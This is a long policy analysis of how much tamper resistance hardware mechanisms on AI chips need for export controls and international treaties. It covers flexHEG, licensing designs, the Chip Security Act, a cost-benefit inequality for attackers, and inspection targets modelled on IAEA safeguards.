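Petrie and colleagues point out, however, that a state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing new ones without the mechanism. Once breaking the old chips is slower and more expensive than making new ones, strengthening the enclosure further does little to keep that state in the agreement. A stronger enclosure would still restrain a state with no chip industry, because it can't make replacements.

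### The case for building it anyway

Petrie and colleagues don't think these uncertainties are a reason to wait. They are confident that some variant of flexHEG is technically feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. They acknowledge that critics who find the idea excessive, or too slow to arrive in time, may be right, but they argue that the research is likely enough to be useful in some form to be worth funding.

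Several of those uses don't need an enclosure that can withstand a state. A weaker device could make domestic regulation less intrusive. A small number of trusted prototypes could let countries run tests on each other's models without exposing the models or the tests. Better hardware security would also help companies protect their models from theft, which gives them a commercial reason to develop some of the parts. In August 2025 Nora Ammann, a co-author, argued in the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that such verification could ease the tension between giving people wide access to AI and keeping it secure.

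For treaties, Petrie and Aarne rely on several layers of protection. An attacker would have to defeat the chip and also deceive the inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies looking for cheating. They compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations more costly through impromptu inspections. The comparison is poor because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. If anything, that history shows how much a determined state can hide when verification is weak.

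The more general point about layers is better supported. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in verification technology. If so, a treaty need not wait for an enclosure that no state can open. But flexHEG would then also be less necessary, and Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler methods might be enough if the main states trusted each other sufficiently.

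The case for research is therefore strong, but the case for relying on the resulting devices is weaker. A prototype with unknown tamper resistance does little harm in a laboratory, but relying on it in a treaty could be worse than having no device, because a state that had secretly learned to defeat it could continue forbidden work while its rivals held back. Random inspections reduce this danger only if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

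### Prototypes and funding calls

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an early prototype that used off-the-shelf components and cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They presented it as a starting point for other researchers and said it would not meet all the security requirements. The early prototypes were not meant to establish how much tamper resistance is achievable.

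The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $1 million to $4 million and wanted compelling prototypes within 12 months. Applicants had to define their own conditions for success, so a team could have set a numerical target for tamper resistance, but the call did not require one.

Longview Philanthropy's later call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offers $2 million to $10 million in total and is more specific about the attacker, using the three kinds of adversary from *Secure, Governable Chips*. According to the call, governments can verify the behaviour of minimal adversaries without special hardware, and overt adversaries probably cannot be stopped from tampering successfully. The call concentrates on covert adversaries, whom a high enough chance of failure or discovery could deter.

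This position is firmer than "state-level" and sets a lower target. It still covers states that want to hide their cheating, but no longer covers states that openly break a treaty, which the tamper response was supposed to stop. If Longview is right, flexHEG could help states check that others are complying, but could not force a state to comply.

Longview also considers giving $2 million to $10 million to start a dedicated organisation that would produce working flexHEG devices in two to three years. The top of that range matches the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for the full programme. In the call, Longview asks for enclosure designs that fit leading Nvidia chips with little loss of performance, and it would pay for specialists to attack them. It doesn't specify how long an enclosure should withstand attack or how much breaking it should cost, but it does want location checks to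 be accurate to within about 100 to 500 kilometres.

The US Department of Defense uses similarly general language for a related problem. Its *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes a $4.8 million project, led by Northrop Grumman, to build a secure prototype based on commercial graphics processors. The prototype is for equipment near the front line, where an enemy might capture it, and the department wants security "significantly beyond what is commercially supportable". This compares the prototype with existing products, so a treaty negotiator could not tell from it how much an attacker would have to spend.

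## Export-control proposals: making circumvention cost more than it is worth

Export controls may need less tamper resistance than a treaty between rival states, because smuggling is usually a business. A smuggler wants to resell chips at a profit, and the customer wants computing power at a tolerable price. If the cost of tampering uses up the profit, both should lose interest, even if a state laboratory could still defeat the protection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, therefore count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defends firmware features on similar grounds, because they reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, though they don't replace export controls.

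### The bargain as an inequality

Suppose an attacker wants *N* unrestricted chips. Each attempt to alter a chip costs *c* in labour and equipment and succeeds with probability *s*. A failed attempt ruins a chip worth *P*. It takes 1/*s* attempts on average to get one working chip, so the cost of tampering for each chip that works is

*K* = (*c* + *P*)/*s* − *P*.

The last term is there because the attacker still has one good chip at the end. The attacker also pays *F* to find the attack in the first place, and has a chance *q* of incurring a penalty *L*. If *G* is what an unrestricted chip is worth to the attacker beyond its purchase price, tampering is a bad bargain when

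*F* + *N* × *K* + *q* × *L* > *N* × *G*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip costs $30,000 and is worth $45,000 to a customer who can't buy it legally, so *G* is $15,000. Each tampering attempt costs $2,000. If 80% of attempts succeed, *K* is $10,000, and tampering pays unless penalties or the cost of finding the attack make up the difference. If only half succeed, *K* is $34,000 and tampering loses money on every chip. The break-even success rate is about 71%.

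A government can also change the other terms. Penalties matter most for people it can reach. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the US Commerce Department can fine foreign resellers on its own authority, but criminal cases depend on indictment and extradition. A customer in China may have little to fear except losing future supply. Legitimate buyers would have more to lose under the promises of market access described earlier. CNAS (2024) also recommends a version of these promises.

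The gain from circumvention falls if a smuggled chip is less useful even after someone has unlocked it. Besides licensing, the security goals in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* include selling chips in fixed sets and limiting their bandwidth. A smuggler who gets past the licence but can't connect enough chips has less to offer a company that wants to train a large model. The gain also falls when complying is easy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location verification could reduce the burden on honest owners by letting them show that they haven't diverted their chips.

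An attacker will compare the cost of tampering with the cost of getting the same computing power in other ways, such as buying unprotected chips or renting chips abroad. Once tampering costs more than the cheapest alternative, further tamper resistance achieves nothing. Older chips therefore limit what a new mechanism can achieve. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the first reports about these mechanisms, goes further and argues that there is no protection at all unless every sufficiently powerful chip has the mechanism. That goes too far for a scheme meant to raise costs, since unprotected chips may be scarce or slow.

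### Licences and fixed sets

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, considers two mechanisms for export control, offline licensing and the fixed set. RAND, an American research institute, published the working paper in January 2024. The paper examines the threats to such mechanisms, how an attacker might compromise them and what protections are available. Its aim is to find technical solutions that could exempt some advanced chips from export rules that would otherwise cover them. Such an exemption, like relaxing an export ban, requires more confidence in the mechanism than using it as an extra safeguard does.

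Offline licensing and fixed sets can need very different levels of protection to cancel the same gain. Suppose a forbidden cluster of 10,000 chips is worth $50 million more to its owner than the same chips used within the rules. Under offline licensing, the owner must unlock all 10,000, so tampering that costs more than $5,000 per chip cancels the gain. If the chips instead come in fixed sets of 250, the owner must join 40 sets. If one altered chip per set can act as a bridge, tampering must cost more than $1.25 million per altered chip. If every chip enforces the limit separately, the owner must alter all 10,000 and the threshold drops back to $5,000, which makes the fixed sets much easier to protect.

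Petrie follows Kulp and colleagues in prioritising defence against cheap, scalable attacks. This priority suits a defence against smugglers, who have little use for a method that takes an expert a week per chip. Participants in the 2024 workshop behind O'Gara and colleagues' paper considered a broader range of uses, including verifying how companies develop AI, and their target also covers attacks by states.

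Petrie proposes a firmware design for offline licensing and concludes that it might be "robust enough to make workarounds unreliable or very expensive", a standard close to the export-control criterion. In the inequality, "unreliable" means a low *s* and "very expensive" a high *c*. Petrie doesn't estimate either, and bases the claim on a list of security features. The list gives high importance to a check that the chip runs only approved, current firmware, and to memory that an attacker can't easily modify. Nvidia's public documentation implies that the H100 has both. Tamper evidence and tamper-proofing are rated only medium, which makes sense if the main worry is an attack that spreads cheaply through software.

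However, one firmware flaw could bring the cost of repeating an attack close to zero. The chip will accept any approved release that is at least as new as the last one installed, so a flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners don't update. Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release, review by people outside the chip companies and a bug bounty. Governments might also relax export controls on a chip if nobody finds significant bugs, which would give its maker a reason to avoid bugs in the design.

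Petrie's licences also let a smuggled chip work for a while without any tampering. The chip records which licences it has used in secure memory, which may hold only tens or hundreds of entries. With fifty entries and twelve-day licences, the memory would be full in less than two years. Petrie suggests longer licences, but these would also let a smuggled chip work for longer. Owners could also stockpile licences while they can still get them, so regulators might require proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

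### Locks throughout the chip and an enclosure around it

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, has a much more specific target. The aim is to prevent the main attacker, a secret non-government project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. A more ambitious version is to withstand a state that possesses the chips and attacks them openly.

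The design puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip. A block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence that works only for that number. After checking the signature, the block allows a set amount of work and then locks. Its allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, so a chip with many locked blocks produces faulty results. The main version of the block contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

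Petrie argues that this reverses the usual advantage of the attacker, who normally has to succeed only once. A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If an attacker could get past each block with 99.9% reliability, and had to get past 5,000 of them without a mistake, the chance of ending up with a working chip would be

0.999<sup>5000</sup> ≈ 0.7%.

The attacker would use up about 150 chips for each success, which would cost more than $4 million at $30,000 per chip. The protection uses blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

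The calculation assumes that each block must be defeated separately, which would not hold if all the blocks shared a flaw. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, with different cryptography or none, so that no single discovery defeats them all. To guard against theft of the signing key, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

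The paper does estimate an attacker's effort for one kind of block, a backup design that uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at worst about half the secret and would need roughly 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, guesses to forge a licence, which would take about a year if the block allows one guess per second. The estimate is clear and easy to check, but it covers only guessing. The paper gives no equivalent figure for physical attacks on the main design.

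The $1 billion is the attacker's budget, and Petrie doesn't estimate what it could achieve. Spread over 10,000 chips, it comes to $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100. No smuggler would pay that much to resell the chips. With 100,000 chips it falls to $10,000 each, which could conceivably be profitable. So at the lower end of Petrie's range, the target is well above what the commercial criterion requires, and it would make sense mainly against someone who wanted the computing power for reasons other than profit.

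The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposal, mentioned earlier as a use for flexHEG, would protect exported chips with an enclosure. IFP recommends a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million. It argues that companies are unlikely to develop the technology in time, and that monitoring without hardware protection can be tampered with in many low-cost ways. The enclosure's response to an intrusion should make the hardware "extremely difficult to compromise", but the proposal doesn't specify the attacker or how much time or money a successful attack should require. The programme would be a good opportunity to find out what an attack would take, since independent researchers could examine its designs.

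### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, leaves the level of tamper resistance to officials. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate companion bill. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, argues that it would make export controls more effective and advanced American technology harder for China to obtain. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $12 million in federal spending up to 2031.

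The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days.

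The March text of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" within a year of enactment. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. Neither "reliable" nor "practicable" specifies which attackers the mechanism must resist or how much money or time it should take to defeat, so the Commerce Department would have to decide what the terms mean.

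The department might not require any tamper resistance in the chip. The bill's definition of a security mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and periodic audits at the buyer's premises, and Rehman points out that one of these would be enough. If the department required only audits, a smuggler could leave the chips alone and deceive the auditors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of doing this. Prosecutors say the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

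Rehman wants inspections to be random because owners who know the date can move things around beforehand. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger check, in which an inspector chooses chips by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner had sold 10% of its chips to a smuggler, a random request for 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. Such checks could raise *q* a great deal without any change to the chip, although embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped labels.

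The bill deals with tampering mainly through reporting, and successive versions have changed who must report and when. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) would have required exporters to report credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to. The March 2026 version would give Commerce a year to write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. It lists efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism as examples.

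Under the original text, an owner who disabled the location check might have gone unreported if nobody had credible information about it. The March text is stronger here because a chip's failure to respond would itself lead to a report, after a reasonable time for repairs. The owner would therefore have to fake a convincing response, which should be harder than preventing one.

A later version weakened this. The defence-bill amendment dated 28 June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), provides for a rule that "may include a reporting requirement", so Commerce could leave the requirement out if that wording survives.

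The March text gives Commerce two years to assess better mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so stronger protection might be four years away. Rehman notes that the original text allowed one year for the assessment and required Commerce to act on the results, while the later text only permits it to.

### Objections from industry and policy researchers

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

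The public evidence mostly supports Foster on building the mechanism. Avellar and Grunewald report that basic location verification already works on the H100, and that Nvidia is developing its own version. They too expect the firmware to cost under $1 million, but the servers that time the replies would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A low cost to build the mechanism does not mean it would be expensive to defeat.

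On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that with Nvidia's opt-in fleet-management service, the operator installs the reporting program and can also disable or remove it. If Fleet Intelligence works the same way, a customer could remove it without tampering with the chip. Doing so would break an agreement with Nvidia, and the deterrent would be Nvidia's response to the missing reports.

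Rajaraman and colleagues propose a stronger alternative that puts a 5G radio and a lock inside the chip's own package. To keep working, the chip would have to answer timed challenges through a nearby base station. In their simulations, the system rejected every reply relayed by fibre from 300 kilometres away. The chip runs on short-lived permission, so a compliant chip that misses a challenge pauses until it passes the next one. An earlier design would have erased the chip's key, which could permanently disable honest customers' hardware. Chip makers have good reason to worry about that risk, and the new design largely removes it. But it assumes that the package is tamper-resistant, and Rajaraman and colleagues don't estimate the cost of breaking into it.

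Andreas Schumacher makes a broader criticism of the goal itself in *Trusted Chips*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argues that "trusted chip" means too many things to be a useful policy goal. Security features add cost, and while processors and non-volatile memory can support them, such features aren't feasible for much of the remaining 70 to 80 percent of the semiconductor market, which includes simpler devices such as sensors. Schumacher favors agreeing on specific objectives and improving existing tools, including export controls.

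The point about feasibility is weak against proposals for AI chips, because these chips are expensive enough to absorb some extra cost and are processors, one of the categories that Schumacher says can support security features. The criticism of vague goals is much stronger. Schumacher wants policymakers to decide how much certainty counts as success, and suggests that an export-control agency might be satisfied with 95 percent compliance.

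The significance of a 95 percent compliance rate depends on who gets the other 5 percent. If an exporting country sold a million chips, 50,000 could be diverted. These might matter little to national security if they were spread among hundreds of small buyers, but a single buyer who collected them all could build a large training cluster. A compliance rate would therefore need to be paired with a limit on how many chips any one buyer could plausibly gather.

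CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Most proponents don't claim they can. Avellar and Grunewald would use verification to detect violations, followed by investigations and penalties. The inequality also implies that chip controls need institutional enforcement, since *q* and *L* depend on inspectors and courts.

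Rohlf raises the most serious objection to the cost-benefit approach, because he accepts something close to its criterion but doubts that designers can meet it. He writes that a mechanism must be extremely costly to defeat, and that the attacker's total cost should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. But he expects attackers to invest heavily and to find and exploit whatever flaws exist. He also thinks state-level attackers who can buy many chips can usually overcome hardware protections.

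If Rohlf is right, a state could develop the attack in its own laboratories and share it, so smugglers would not have to pay *F*, the cost of the first break. The mechanism would then depend on the cost of repeating the attack. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes a design meant to keep that cost high even for an attacker who knows exactly how the chip works. Petrie's firmware design is more vulnerable because a software flaw could be almost free to reuse.

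### What an unlocked chip is worth

A designer needs to estimate both the cost of tampering and the gain from it. The licensing proposals mainly address the cost, which they mostly describe without figures, and they contain even less about the gain. Smuggling cases provide some evidence about the gain. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. They also describe an October 2026 indictment alleging the diversion of more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

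These figures measure the size of the trade, not the gain per chip, but they help show what smugglers could afford. A network that handled $300 million of servers and put 5% of that into tampering would have $15 million to spend. A target that assumed a lone amateur with a few thousand dollars would therefore be much too low, even for a purely commercial attacker.

The size of the trade can also show how much a given cost would hurt smugglers. At $30,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips. If tampering added $5,000 to the cost of each, smugglers would need about $170 million more every three months. That might end the trade if their margins were thin, but if customers were willing to pay the extra $5,000, the trade would continue at a higher price.

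The most useful missing figure is probably the difference between a smuggled chip's price in China and the same chip's price where it is legal. This difference is roughly the most smugglers could spend on tampering without raising their prices, since it also has to cover their other expenses. It may understate what a military laboratory would pay, but it would give designers a starting point for ordinary commercial customers.

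The difference will also change with the law. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the same defence package, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. This would make the legal supply scarcer and probably raise the price of smuggled chips, so a mechanism that was just strong enough under the old rules might be too weak under the new ones.

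## Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

A target can specify the probability that inspectors detect tampering within a given time, instead of the cost of getting into the chip, because fear of discovery can deter an owner who could easily afford to alter it. Such a target suits treaties better than export controls, because a treaty can oblige states to admit inspectors, whereas a smuggler won't submit chips for inspection.

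### Three attackers and two standards

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) contains the fullest recent case for this kind of target. It divides attackers into three tiers.

Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. Ansari expects them to attack mainly through software, and thinks existing features such as signed firmware could stop them in principle. Well-resourced groups outside government, working in countries with lax enforcement, could also attack some chips physically with commercially available equipment, though not on an industrial scale. For both tiers, Ansari's standard is that circumvention should cost more than compliance, which is close to the export-control criterion. This standard might be hard to meet with some designs. For example, Ansari suspects that Petrie's tiny off-switch blocks leave little room for the protections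 found in smartcards and payment terminals.

For states with specialised laboratories, Ansari drops the cost requirement and requires only that tampering leave evidence that someone can find later by inspecting chips, cutting them open or noticing inconsistencies in a register. Ansari compares this "tamper-evident assurance" to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

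There are two reasons to set the more lenient standard for the strongest attacker, a state. Ansari thinks even a state couldn't realistically alter thousands of chips one by one, and a state that wants to stay in a treaty has to hide its cheating. The flexHEG designers also accept tamper evidence for verifying what a chip has already done.

Tamper evidence is less useful against a weakness inserted during design or manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. Nobody would need to open the chips afterwards, so the seals would stay intact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and comparing them with the agreed design. It would be easy to draw a compromised chip if the whole production run had the weakness, but much harder to recognise it, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

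Ansari wants tampering by states to be "sufficiently detectable" but doesn't give a number. A 20% chance of discovery within five years and a 95% chance within a month could both fit the phrase, but they would probably have very different effects on a state considering cheating.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already proposed a monitoring scheme to catch covert attackers. Each chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the owner's training records. The scheme is meant to detect, with high probability, a forbidden training run from the past few months, even if government hackers try to defeat the system. If an owner could secretly disable the snapshots, the inspectors would have nothing to check.

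*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes inspections to catch this kind of tampering. Inspectors pick chips at random by their unique identifiers, the data centre's operator gives them access, and they check the chips for alterations. They do the same at storage sites and soon after manufacture. Many of the visits are at short notice. Cameras also monitor the chips in data centres, in storage and in transit.

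These measures work best together. Someone has to inspect the seals, and choosing chips at random lets inspectors check a small share without the owner knowing which ones to leave intact. Short notice gives the owner little time to repair or swap tampered chips. Cameras cover the periods between visits. Inspectors also need a complete list of chips to choose from, so Shavit proposes monitoring the supply chain to stop owners understating how many they have.

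*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that such a scheme needs secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, meaning impractical to disable or undermine discreetly. The definition covers digital and physical tampering, as well as switching secure boot off if it is optional. The chip also needs a private key that its owner can't read or overwrite without leaving evidence. Random inspections are necessary unless the chip is fully tamper-proof.

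The evidence could instead come from separate devices that record network traffic or power use, each in its own tamper-evident enclosure. These devices could be simpler than AI chips, and engineers could add them to existing servers. But precise measurement might require one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Installing one per server rack would be cheaper, but the larger margin of error would make forbidden work easier to hide.

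*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checking chips for tampering as easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with". Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has 100,000 chips and has secretly altered 1,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they draw at least one altered chip is

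1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%.

The size of the stock hardly matters. The same sample would work about as well for a million chips of which 10,000 were altered.

Drawing an altered chip is not the same as recognising it. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of detection falls to

1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup> ≈ 78%.

Inspectors would have to examine about 600 chips to get back to a 95% chance of catching the tampering. Cameras could make up some of the difference. If they had an independent 50% chance of catching it, the combined chance with the original 300 inspections would be about 89%.

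The share of altered chips makes a much larger difference. If the state alters only 10 of its 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one, and inspectors would need to examine roughly 26,000 for a 95% chance. Random inspection therefore works well when cheating requires many altered chips, such as hiding a large training run from the chips' own logs, but badly when a few are enough, as they might be for joining small clusters into a forbidden large one. Belfield (2025) similarly argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that random audits would probably catch the diversion of chips because a frontier training run needs so many.

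The chance of detection also grows over time. Inspectors who examined 75 chips every quarter would have a 53% chance of drawing an altered one in the first quarter and a 95% chance by the end of a year, if the chips stayed altered. If the forbidden project took only three months, inspectors would get just one round of inspections before it finished.

Inspectors also need to avoid accusing honest states. If their check wrongly flagged 1% of untampered chips, a state that had altered nothing would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in a sample of 300. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a check that wrongly flags no more than about one untampered chip in 6,000. A seal that often breaks during ordinary repairs would far exceed that rate.

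### The record of seals

The history of tamper-indicating seals suggests that recognition rates could be well below half. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, examined 79 types of seal, several in use or under consideration for nuclear security. The researchers found quick, low-tech ways to defeat every type. Price was a poor guide to a seal's security, but cheap changes appeared able to greatly improve many of the seals.

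Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) reported 132 successful entries on 94 different seals, ranging from adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed another 198 seals. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) concluded that every seal can be defeated, and that manufacturers and users usually overestimate, often greatly, how hard their own seals are to defeat.

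This evidence doesn't transfer directly to AI chips. Chips that cost $30,000 could justify a much better enclosure than a strip of tape, and a state tampering with them would also have to avoid cameras and surprise visits. But a state could use far more sophisticated methods than the Los Alamos researchers needed. If inspectors recognised only 5% of altered chips, examining 300 from a stock with 1% altered would give a 14% chance of detection, rather than the 95% chance they would have if they recognised every altered chip.

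A detection target therefore still requires measuring how hard it is to break into a chip without leaving a mark that inspectors would recognise, which may be much harder than just breaking in. This should preferably be measured by hiring skilled attackers to alter some chips and then asking inspectors to pick them out.

Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) propose an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds information that tampering destroys. A conventional seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, and by then the intruder may have hidden or erased the evidence or fitted a counterfeit. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would have to restore the destroyed information. An enclosure that erases a chip's secret key works in much the same way, provided that its sensors detect the intrusion. The chip can then no longer sign an inspector's challenge, so the inspector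 doesn't have to look for physical damage.

### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The IAEA has a target with a quantity, a deadline and a probability, which AI proposals mostly lack. The quantity, called a "significant quantity", is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses during processing.

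The deadline is based on the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, practised the process and tested the rest of the device. Inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time. The agency sets timeliness goals on this basis and uses them to decide how often to inspect.

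| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure, unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

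For sampling, the agency uses a detection probability of 90% where it wants a high level and 20% where a low level is enough. It usually keeps the false alarm probability at 5% or less.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts where these numbers came from. The agency's standard safeguards agreement called for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" without defining either term. An advisory group of technical experts worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 proposed figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still has the same significant quantities and conversion times.

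The quantities and conversion times come from estimates of what a state needs to make a weapon, but the detection probabilities depend more on judgement. The agency chooses them in advance as inputs to its sampling plans. It describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", so it would be hard to show that a 90% chance of detection deters a state when 70% would not.

Because the assumptions are explicit, critics can challenge them more precisely than they could challenge a target like "secure against states". Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. He accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal, partly because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he finds it puzzling that the timeliness goal is a month, since the parts could be ready by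 then. He also thinks even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep actual inspections less frequent than the goals require.

The IAEA assumes that the state is capable and well prepared, and bases its target on whether inspectors would notice in time, not on an estimate of the attacker's budget. AI treaties could do the same, although the attacker's resources would still affect how well it could hide tampering.

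### A significant quantity of chips

The counterpart for AI would be the smallest number of altered chips that might let a state complete a prohibited training run. Thresholds in treaty proposals could help set this number, but none serves quite the same purpose.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It leaves the exact threshold to policymakers and notes that a limit of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical. It also suggests halving the threshold for each part of a verification scheme, so that a state can't combine two violations that are each slightly too small to count.

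*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) is closer to the IAEA's approach. It uses a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, which lets owners keep clusters of up to about 16 H100s unregistered. Parshall asks how many inspections, aided by electricity data, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert training network within two years.

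Parshall derives the two years from how quickly AI improves. A very long training run isn't worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. If a treaty slowed annual growth to 6% in hardware performance for the price, 50% in the efficiency of algorithms and 3% in spending, the longest worthwhile run would be

1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years.

This is the closest equivalent in the AI proposals to a conversion time. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the search would need around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace-safety agency carries out.

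But the study is about finding undeclared chips, not altered ones, and the 16-chip limit is for registration. A cluster of 16 chips could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. A more useful starting point is Parshall's estimate that a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take roughly 20,000 H100s two years. If inspectors were mainly concerned about a hidden run of that size, 20,000 altered chips could be the significant quantity.

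Unlike the amount of plutonium, though, the number of chips needed depends on the time available. Around 240,000 H100s could do the same work in two months. Suppose a state has a million chips and inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If the state alters 20,000 and trains slowly, inspectors need to examine about 150 chips over two years for a 95% chance of catching it. If it alters 240,000 and trains quickly, they need to examine only 11, but must do so within two months. Frequent visits would therefore matter more than large samples for catching fast violations.

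The quantity would also need regular revision. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but if algorithms became 50% more efficient each year, a quantity of 20,000 chips would fall to about 13,000 after one year and 9,000 after two. Parshall estimates that algorithms now improve about threefold a year, which would reduce the quantity to under 7,000 after the first year. An agreement could fix the method of calculation and let a technical body update the result.

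### When inspectors can't get in

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that traditional inspection may not suit AI, because inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. That is true of ordinary chips, but Shavit's inspectors would read the chip's own records and check them for signs of tampering. The paper favours technology that monitors chips in real time and ideally prevents violations. The case for prevention is harder to rebut, because inspectors who find altered chips after a run has finished may be too late to contain the model. As Ansari notes, people can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material.

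Inspection also gives no protection once a state openly breaks an agreement and expels the inspectors. The IAEA treats a refusal of access as an anomaly, so other states would at least have a warning. But a state with 240,000 H100s could complete the run in the example two months later, which would leave little time for sanctions or negotiation.

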